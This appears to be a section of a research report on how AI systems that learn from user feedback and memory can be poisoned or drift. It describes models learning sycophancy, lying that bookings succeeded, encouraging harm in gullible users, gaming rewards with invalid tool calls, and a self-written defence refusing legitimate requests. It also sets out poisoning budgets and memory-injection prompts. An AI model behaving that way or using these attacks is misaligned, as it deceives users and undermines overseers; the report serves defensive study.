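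The new signal probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the ratings, which would have measured their effect directly.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests look good. Under this policy, a few trained testers could outweigh a much larger number of satisfied users. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, though volunteers may like different things from other users.

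### Why checking the sources would not have helped

OpenAI's explanation gives no sign of hostile accounts or unusual bursts of ratings. Contribution caps, diversity rules and reputation scores would therefore probably have let most of the data through, though OpenAI has not said so.

Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. If frequent and occasional raters share this preference, counting only one rating per account leaves the ten-point gap unchanged. Adding more independent raters doesn't remove it either, though it does reduce the standard error of the 70% figure, from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 ratings to about 0.5 with 10,000. The extra ratings make the operator more certain that people like flattery without showing whether it is good for them.

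A reputation based on agreement with other raters could make the problem worse by giving less weight to the minority who dislike flattery. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter checks a rating against what another person later likes, so it would also reward raters who correctly predicted that others would enjoy flattery.

Even a rule like the one in Community Notes might fail. A chatbot that agrees with whichever user it is talking to may get approval from both conservatives and progressives. The two groups would be approving of different answers, but an operator who looked only for approval from both would conclude that the model had broad support.

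### How much ratings should count against other signals

The operator can still limit the weight of the whole rating signal. In a simple version, the total reward for an answer is

total = (1 − w) · primary reward + w · rating reward

where w is the weight of users' ratings. Imagine that a candid answer about the cereal cafe has a primary reward of 0.8 and a rating reward of 0.5, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch happens at one third, so two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards users' approval could be harmless separately and harmful together.

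OpenAI's posts do not give the actual weights. Meta has published some from experiments with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can mark an answer with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and varied its weight while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

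| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model also became noticeably less helpful by Meta's own measure, and it started saying goodbye when users didn't want to leave. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the model learned to imitate the end of a pleasant conversation.

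Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted hearts and the hearts that ten earlier versions had received. They suggest using the prediction in a release gate, together with separate tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed a release gate based on the prediction alone, because users liked it.

Another team at Meta decided not to train directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the team's model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. They also often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded only the final answer, so a reward model trained on their ratings favoured long answers over questions.

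Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, and used users' reactions only to help choose which sample answers to train on. This limits the influence of one type of feedback, much as a contribution cap limits the influence of one account.

Part of the reason was the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model based on user traffic preferred it to the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, but one based on internal conversations preferred it in only 43.7%. When Meta released the version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and tries to keep either from preferring a new version more than 65% of the time. However, they aimed to increase engagement, so their success doesn't show that the model gave better advice.

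### Learning to target 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model can tell which users will reward bad behaviour. The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama with eight billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. The researchers then trained it with KTO on the conversations these users had rated especially high or low, and started the next round with the new model.

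There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy sessions, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political discussions, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views were.

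At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy sessions more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible.

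Good ratings from the other 98% of users did not prevent this, because their conversations contained different cues, so the model could earn the most approval by treating the two groups differently. As with poisoned ratings about an obscure company, there was little honest feedback on the cases that mattered.

An average over all users hides the problem. Suppose a new model raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 70% to 95%, while approval among everyone else stays at 70%. Overall approval rises to 70.5%, which an A/B test would record as a small improvement. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about two with vulnerable users, and testers who were not vulnerable would see nothing wrong in their own. The GPT-4o update was easier to catch because it flattered so many people that they complained within two days.

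Standard tests also failed to detect the targeting. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to change its behaviour towards vulnerable users, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve its benchmark scores, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

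Williams and colleagues had more success when they used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, as an outside check on whether users' approval was deserved. But after this filter stopped the booking assistant from lying, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. In the therapy sessions, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

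These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward harmful answers. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how often a current commercial model would behave this way. They do suggest one advantage of using paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

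*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than average.

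The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. When users appeared to regret acting on the assistant's value judgments or following its scripts, the approval rate was below average. These data are observational, so other differences between the conversations could explain the ratings. But the results fit the idea that people judge advice differently once they know its consequences.

### Asking people after they know the outcome

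In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its longer post, published three days after the rollback, listed process changes to testing, release decisions and communication. The list does not explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would receive.

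The best evidence for collecting feedback later comes from a simulated shop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can make them too optimistic. If they learn the outcome first, misleading them no longer gets a better rating.

The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from simulated raters. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a language model had simulated the result of the purchase. The researchers then recruited 200 people to test the assistants in ten shopping scenarios, with requirements such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

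| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between the two assistants and slightly favoured the one that misled people.

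Shopping advice is easy to judge because buyers can soon check whether a television has the right resolution. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good, and can never see what would have happened otherwise. Simulating the outcome is faster, but the result is only as reliable as the model that produces it.

An operator could also learn from what people do later instead of asking them. Kongsilp suggests using returned goods, cancelled bookings and repeated requests, since customers who thank an assistant out of politeness may still send the product back. This approach is untested over long periods. Netflix already does something similar with a recommender, described in *GenRec* (2026), that weights each training example by its predicted connection with long-term satisfaction. Netflix uses predictions because the real long-term measures are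 noisy and arrive late.

If developers wait to use feedback on a system that changes often, the feedback may describe a model that is no longer in use. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement among active users than training on prompts from earlier versions.

Long-term use can also be mistaken for long-term satisfaction. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well on daily return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Even if this was because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, frequent use was a poor sign that someone was doing well.

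OpenAI has said that it tracks whether people return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. A company with such a goal can use a long-term measure and still favour a model that people find hard to leave.

### Who gives ratings

If only one message in a thousand receives a reaction, the few people who react have a large influence on the model everyone else uses. At Meta, heart reactions were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on them learns mainly from those conversations, so it may answer questions about tax or medicine in a tone that suits a companion.

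People who rate answers can also differ from people who complain. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the April update, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's most vocal users hated it. Neither group necessarily represents the hundreds of millions of users who didn't rate answers or complain.

Different rating habits can mislead a model even if everyone is honest. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Their reward models could therefore predict reactions partly from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer.

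The same could happen with languages. If speakers of language A give a thumbs down to 10% of good answers and speakers of language B to 30%, a reward model trained on all the ratings together may learn that text in language B is worse. This does little harm as long as training only compares answers in the same language. But if the AI system sometimes replies in language A to people who write in language B, those replies could receive a higher reward, and training would make them more common.

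Nie and colleagues corrected a reward model that favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. They collected more comparisons and trained the chatbot on examples of its failures, which reduced replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5%. The bias was in a model of annotators' preferences, so it doesn't show that Hindi speakers rate more harshly. An operator can guard against differences in rating habits by comparing each rating with the average for the same language and type of conversation.

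Correcting for people who do not respond is harder. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the extreme scarcity of direct answers about satisfaction and cites a method called *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives each response a weight of

1 / probability of responding

For example, a service might have 10,000 heavy users, 90% of them satisfied, and 10,000 light users, 50% of them satisfied. If 2% of heavy users and 0.5% of light users answer a questionnaire, the service receives 200 responses from heavy users and 50 from light users. The unweighted satisfaction rate is 82%. Weighting each heavy user's response by 50 and each light user's by 200 gives the correct rate of 70%.

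This works only if the people who respond are typical of their group. If dissatisfied light users stop using the service before they receive the questionnaire, no weight can recover their opinions. The method also gives each response from a group that responds less often more influence, here four times as much. An attacker whose accounts pass as light users would therefore need only a quarter as many responses for the same effect. An operator that corrects for unequal participation still needs to limit what each account can contribute.

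## Models that update within hours, and how far slow poisoning can move them

OpenAI took about two days to decide that its April update to GPT-4o was unacceptable, and another day to restore the old version. In that time, a company that retrains on its users' reactions every five hours, as the code editor company Cursor has done, could release 14 models. Rapid updates let a company correct mistakes sooner, but leave less time to notice problems with the data.

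### A new checkpoint every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Users work with the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, and produce billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).
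2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through regression tests, including its own coding benchmark, and releases it if it is not significantly worse.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter. Users typically react within an hour of receiving an edit, which is enough time to notice a crash but often not enough to discover a security flaw.

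The post doesn't mention a cap on how much one account can contribute or any weighting by account history, though Cursor may have such safeguards without publishing them. Cursor's large batches dilute any one person's feedback, but the attack on Zephyr showed that unrelated feedback does little to protect a model on a subject few people ask about.

The regression tests could also miss a slow decline. Suppose a release gate compares each checkpoint with the previous one and allows a drop of 0.2 percentage points, because scores vary by chance. With 33 checkpoints a week, the score could fall by 6.6 points in that week without any checkpoint failing. An operator can prevent this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from months earlier.

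SpaceX has since acquired Cursor, as IDC (2026) reported in September. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, presents Composer 2.5 as the latest version and still lists real-time training among its announcements, but does not say whether version 2.5 is trained this way. Cursor also uses feedback more slowly. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lee Robinson described how users' reactions and A/B tests between checkpoints help Cursor design evaluations and harder training problems. Feedback can therefore influence a later model even if Cursor never trains on it directly.

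### Why Cursor wants data from the current model

Cursor first used the method for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step, during which Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests.

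Cursor updates its model quickly because its training calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the model being trained. The model tries various suggestions, users accept some and reject others, and training makes the accepted kinds more likely. Suppose an old checkpoint offered to rename variables in 40% of cases and the new one does so in 2%. The old data would contain twenty times as many of these offers as the new model makes, and training on them could push the model much too far in the direction it has already moved.

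Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before while being interrupted less often.

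Under the same formula, false acceptances could teach the model to show flawed suggestions. If honest users accept a flawed suggestion 20% of the time, its expected reward is −0.05 and the model learns to withhold it. But if more than 6.25% of its showings go to accounts that always accept it, the overall acceptance rate passes 25% and the model learns to show it. An attacker would need a huge number of accounts to do this for a common suggestion, but a handful might be enough for one that concerns a rarely used programming library.

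### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer's rewards have gone wrong without any attacker. Composer reads files and runs commands by making *tool calls*, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, and success earns 1 while failure earns −1. A real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, but an invalid call avoids the penalty because Cursor discards the example. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor responded by counting them as failures.

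Giving doubtful data a weight of zero is not a cautious choice if the model can influence which data the operator discards.

The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward never made it stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

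Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes exploits easier to discover. A simulated test just records a higher score for an exploit, whereas people who need working code will object. This argument is good for faults that users can see but weaker for hidden security flaws, and user objections would not have helped with the flattery that many GPT-4o users enjoyed.

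### How far an attacker can push a moving average

Jackson and colleagues report no test of how far hostile users could move Composer. The answer can be calculated for a much simpler learning system. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that protects websites from malicious requests. The detector represents each request as a point, with similar requests close together, and calculates the average position of normal requests. It accepts any request within a distance r of this centre and raises an alarm about the others.

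Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the centre with each request it accepts. The attacker can send requests but cannot alter the stored data. They want to move the centre far enough that the detector accepts a malicious request it would now reject.

The radius r stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain in the journal version that a radius which adapted to traffic would give attackers something else to poison.

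The attacker's best move is to send a request exactly r from the current centre, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector would reject anything farther away, and anything closer would move the centre less. After each update, the attacker repeats this from the new centre.

Suppose first that the detector remembers everything and begins with n honest requests. The first hostile request is one of n + 1 and lies r from the centre, so it moves the average by r / (n + 1). The next moves it by r / (n + 2), and so on. After k hostile requests, the total shift is

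r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ r · ln(1 + k/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each request moves the centre less than the one before, because it joins a larger average.

Now suppose that the detector forgets. It gives every new request a weight of 1/n, so the influence of old requests gradually fades. Each hostile request then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, and k of them move it by

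r · k/n

Kloft and Laskov find the same average shift for a detector that stores exactly n requests and deletes one at random whenever a new one arrives. They conclude that deleting the oldest request is no safer.

The table shows how many hostile requests an attacker needs if n is 1,000 and no honest requests arrive in the meantime.

| Shift of the centre | Detector remembers everything | Detector forgets |
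|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A long memory protects strongly against large shifts but hardly at all against small ones, which can be enough to let an attack through. In Kloft and Laskov's tests of 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, the malicious requests lay only 0.06r to 0.18r beyond the boundary. They also simulated poisoning a detector that held 250 requests and replaced the most similar one each time it added a new one. The attacker never needed more than about 88 hostile requests, or 35% of the number held.

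Remembering everything also makes the detector slow to follow concept drift. Suppose honest traffic moves permanently to a new average position, still within the radius. A detector with 1,000 stored requests needs 9,000 new ones to move 90% of the way there if it remembers everything, but only about 2,300 if it forgets. However, forgetting old honest data quickly also makes it easier for hostile data to replace them.

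### When honest users pull the centre back

Real attackers usually have to share the system with honest users. Suppose a fraction v of the requests is hostile, and the centre of the forgetting detector has already moved a distance D. A hostile request pushes it r/n farther. An honest one comes, on average, from the original centre, so it pulls the detector back by D/n. The two balance when

v · r = (1 − v) · D

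which gives a maximum average shift of

D = r · v / (1 − v)

| Hostile share of requests | Maximum average shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 15% | 0.18r |
| 20% | 0.25r |
| 50% | 1r |
| 67% | 2r |

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic cannot move the model more than about 0.11r on average, even over years. To move it 2r, they would need two thirds of the traffic.

The maximum does not depend on n, which affects only how soon the attacker reaches it. With 10% hostile traffic, the centre covers half the distance to its limit after about 770 requests if n is 1,000, and after about 77,000 if n is 100,000. In this model, slowing the updates gives the operator more time but does not reduce the eventual damage. Limiting the attacker's share of traffic does reduce it, which is a strong argument for contribution caps.

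Kloft and Laskov calculated that the 20 attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of a site's traffic. They simulated the attack that needed the most, and it failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. On a busy website, even 5% would be a lot of traffic to generate.

This calculation assumes that the detector always accepts honest requests. As the centre moves, some honest requests may fall outside the boundary, and the detector would stop learning from them when they are most needed to pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose measuring the false alarm rate and, if it passes a threshold, restoring a safe version and switching off learning. If at most 0.5% of honest requests cause false alarms, the maximum shift with 10% hostile traffic rises only from 0.111r to 0.117r.

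The limit does not apply directly to language models. Every honest request pulls this detector towards the same centre, but honest feedback on one subject does little to correct a language model poisoned on another. For a language model, it would make more sense to calculate v separately for each subject.

Personalised models also have fewer honest users to offset hostile feedback. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Five hostile developers would be a negligible share of Cursor's users worldwide, but they would be 10% of the users in an organisation with 50 developers.

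### Telling real change from a false pattern

An operator could try to let a model change quickly only when the world has really changed. Many systems do this with a *drift detector*, which checks for signs that the model is out of date, such as a rise in its errors. At the first warning, the system starts saving recent examples and trains a replacement on them. If the signs get stronger, it switches to the replacement.

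*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways to attack systems that adapt to changing data. When nothing is changing, an attacker can send data that make the system replace a good model with one trained on false examples. During a real change, the attacker can send contradictory data to make the system adapt more slowly.

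One study tested five standard detectors on 12 streams of one million to 9.6 million examples, including network attack records and sensor readings. Its first experiment randomly mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. The detectors performed acceptably with up to 10% mislabeled, then began to fail.

In the second experiment, Korycki and Krawczyk inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 invented examples, each group following a consistent false pattern. All five detectors eventually led to results worse than random guessing, even though 100 groups contain only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of a stream of one million. Consistent false examples did more damage than a larger amount of random error, partly because they look like a real change.

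Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal examples from a compressed version. If its reconstructions get worse, the data have probably changed. The detector has two defences against poisoning. One limits how far unusual examples can alter the network, which helped most against random false labels. The other models the noise in the data and ignores inputs that seem corrupted, which helped most against consistent false patterns.

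This detector did better than the other five on every stream. Its average robustness score was 0.82 against random labels and 0.75 against false patterns, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best-ranked standard detector. The printed formula for the score defines a loss, which should be lower for better detectors, but higher values are better in the results, so the figures are more useful for ranking the detectors than for measuring how much they differ.

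The experiments did not include an attacker who knew how the new detector worked and adapted to it. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that a real change becomes increasingly common, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of the data. A patient attacker could violate that assumption by sending false examples steadily. The assumption could also fail for honest reports if a new kind of fraud affects only a small group and their reports never become common.

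An operator can ask experts to check examples that look new, but Korycki and Krawczyk point out that attackers can use up the experts' time and budget by designing false examples to look new, even if the experts recognise every one as false. This is a particular problem for the audits that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend if the operator picks unusual cases instead of auditing at random.

### Learning too much from one episode

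Recent methods extract more from each interaction than a thumbs up or down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the messages that people send after an answer. If someone replies that an answer was too long, the method compares that answer with what the model would have written if it had seen the complaint first, and trains the model towards the second version. Training on real conversations made the model better at following instructions without harming its other abilities. The conversations were already logged, so the test did not include people who wrote complaints to manipulate the training.

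*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a model does real tasks, draws lessons from written descriptions of the results, trains those lessons into its weights and goes back to work. Relying on descriptions makes the method practical, because the developer usually cannot see the user's computer. But without that access, false descriptions are hard to detect.

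One message can contain too little information to justify a permanent change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that a system has to decide what to learn from an interaction and when the lesson applies. Someone who asks for a shorter answer while reading on a phone may want long answers at a desk, and other people may always want long ones. The right *scope* for the lesson could be one conversation, one person or one type of task.

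Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence for AI agents that analyses attacks and writes itself rules to prevent similar ones. After a single staged attack, the defence often wrote a rule that was much too broad and made the agent refuse legitimate requests of the same general kind. The agent's success on these requests fell from 100% to 36%, with all ten runs affected, and to 52% in a second set of runs.

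The defence still blocked the original attack, so it would have passed a test that measured only security. The agent also did as well as before on unrelated tasks. Further attacks did not broaden the rule, so limiting repeated inputs would not have helped. Normal use afterwards brought the success rate back up to only about 60–65%.

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies in the second set of runs. Showing the defence a similar but legitimate request along with the attack raised success from 52% to 82%. Testing each new rule on legitimate requests before saving it, and narrowing the rule if it blocked them, raised success to 88%. With a different agent, the first remedy worked better, reaching 72% compared with 60% for the second.

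These results come from one defence and a few kinds of request, and three newer models resisted the initial attack, so the defence had nothing to learn from. But Noor and Jiang also saw the defence misclassify legitimate activity as an attack and learn a restrictive rule from it, so even an operator who expects no attackers has a reason to test how broadly a new rule applies before keeping it.

### Holding data back before training

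Delay gives an operator time to find bad data before a model learns from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters, using the example of Wikipedia's regular snapshots of its articles, which many AI developers use for training. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one and insert a false statement just before. Volunteers may remove the statement from the article within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

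They estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles in this way if nobody took other precautions. One solution is to visit the articles in random order, which makes the timing hard to predict. Another is to give trusted editors time to correct the captured text before anyone trains on it. Wikipedia's editors already removed false statements quickly, so a short delay would help.

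Kloft and Laskov suggest something similar for their detector. It could, for example, store new requests for 24 hours and learn from them only once there are enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

For a model that learns every five hours, the value of a delay depends on how soon someone finds the bad data. Suppose the operator discovers a group of hostile accounts 18 hours after they begin sending feedback. Without a delay, three updates could have used their feedback. With a 24-hour delay, none would have, and the operator could delete the data. If the operator would never have found the accounts, the delay would only postpone the poisoning by a day.

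A 24-hour delay would remove the main advantage of Cursor's method. The feedback would be about a model four or five checkpoints old, so Cursor would have to train on outdated data or release new checkpoints much less often. All users would also wait longer for improvements.

Cursor could reduce this drawback by delaying only feedback that comes from new accounts or concerns a subject that has suddenly become popular, and using the rest immediately. But like other rules based on account age and velocity, this would delay feedback from honest newcomers and might miss a patient attacker.

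Fast updates help once an operator has found a problem. If Cursor keeps its earlier checkpoints and a record of which data trained each one, it can restore a clean version and train a replacement within hours. A company that updates its model every few months can also restore an old version, but its users may wait months to get back the improvements it removed along with the fault.

### What European law requires

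Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing.

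Suppose a hiring system learns from employers' decisions but mainly shows them candidates it already ranks highly. Employers can hire only the people they see, so their decisions will seem to confirm the ranking. To break this feedback loop, the provider could show employers some candidates the system would normally leave out, and give decisions about those candidates more weight in training.

Article 15 covers deliberate poisoning separately. High-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, and providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Article 15 does not set a maximum update speed or require contribution caps, so providers can choose between the methods described here as long as the result is adequate.

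When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current text. Most of the systems in this report, including spam filters, review sites and ordinary coding assistants, are not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 would not require their operators to take any of these precautions.

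## Assistants that remember: ranking memories by where they came from

Most of the attacks described so far need many inputs, such as 250 ratings or 300 reviews, but an attacker may need only one web page or email, read once by the assistant, to plant a false memory. A single input doesn't arrive unusually fast or exceed a contribution cap. The operator of an assistant with persistent memory therefore has to rely mainly on provenance, and decide how much text from a stranger's website should count compared with what the user has said.

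### How one false entry can act for months

An assistant writes memories, retrieves some of them later, and uses them in an answer or an action. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the language model itself saves them by calling a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and chooses what to save.

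Retrieval usually works by comparing meanings. Software converts the user's new question and each stored entry into a list of numbers, then calculates a similarity score between the question and each entry. The score is close to 1 when the two mean nearly the same. The software then adds the most similar entries to the model's input with the question.

A false entry stays in the store until somebody deletes it, and the software can retrieve it whenever a question resembles it, even after the attacker has left. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about users by hiding instructions in documents that an assistant was asked to read. Some models stored nearly all of them, while at least one stored few. Retrieved false memories often changed what the assistant did.

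Deleting the original entry may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the assistant stores this as a preference and forwards an invoice, it may then store a record of doing so, which becomes a second source for the false preference. The researchers gave assistants sequences of up to 60 tasks, poisoned a single tool result, and tracked the effects on later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, and adapting the poison to a particular system raised its success by about 2% to 31%.

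### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found companies using this method for advertising. In February it reported 50 different prompts from 31 companies, found over 60 days in links sent by email. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which told it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was available online.

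Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the recommendations. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The findings are good evidence that companies try this, but they do not show how often it works.

A system that ranks memories by source can misjudge such prompts, because they appear in the box where the user types. Unless it distinguishes typed text from text supplied by a link, it will record the company's advertisement as the user's own words.

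Microsoft advises security teams to search for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This can catch companies that explicitly instruct the assistant, but it can miss false statements that come without an instruction.

### Plain false statements in 1.2% of the store

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how much damage plain false statements can do. The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the facts needed for each question among about 50 past conversations. Aegis retrieved 15 memories per question and passed them to a language model, which answered 120 questions with an accuracy of 0.850.

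Another language model then wrote three short exchanges for each question, all giving the same false answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The exchanges reused the question's wording but contained no instructions, and nobody tested different versions to find the most effective one. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

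The figure of 1.2% understates how much false text the model received. False entries filled three of the 15 retrieved places (20%), and one of them ranked first for every question. As with ratings about an obscure company, the attacker's share of the material on one subject mattered more than their share of all the material.

The attacker also had an advantage because the model that wrote the false exchanges had access to both the question and the true answer. That is realistic for an assistant with an obvious purpose, such as booking travel, but an outsider would find it harder to guess that a user will ask about their playlists.

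Aegis screens every entry before storing it by checking the format, looking for passwords and other secrets, searching for typical attack phrases, and using a language model to classify doubtful cases. The best version caught 83% of a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool results. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of a set of harmless sentences containing suspicious words, while two widely used detectors flagged 43%. But the screening refused none of the 360 false entries.

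Karunanidhi argues that a better screener of the same kind would not help, because nothing in the sentence about 15 playlists shows that it is false, and a screener that knew the right number would make the memory unnecessary. The argument is convincing for facts that only the user knows. For public facts, an operator could check an entry against an outside source, but that requires more than reading the entry.

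### Why the provenance weight did nothing

If screening can't identify false entries, the system can still rank them lower because of where they came from. Aegis gives each memory a score:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms

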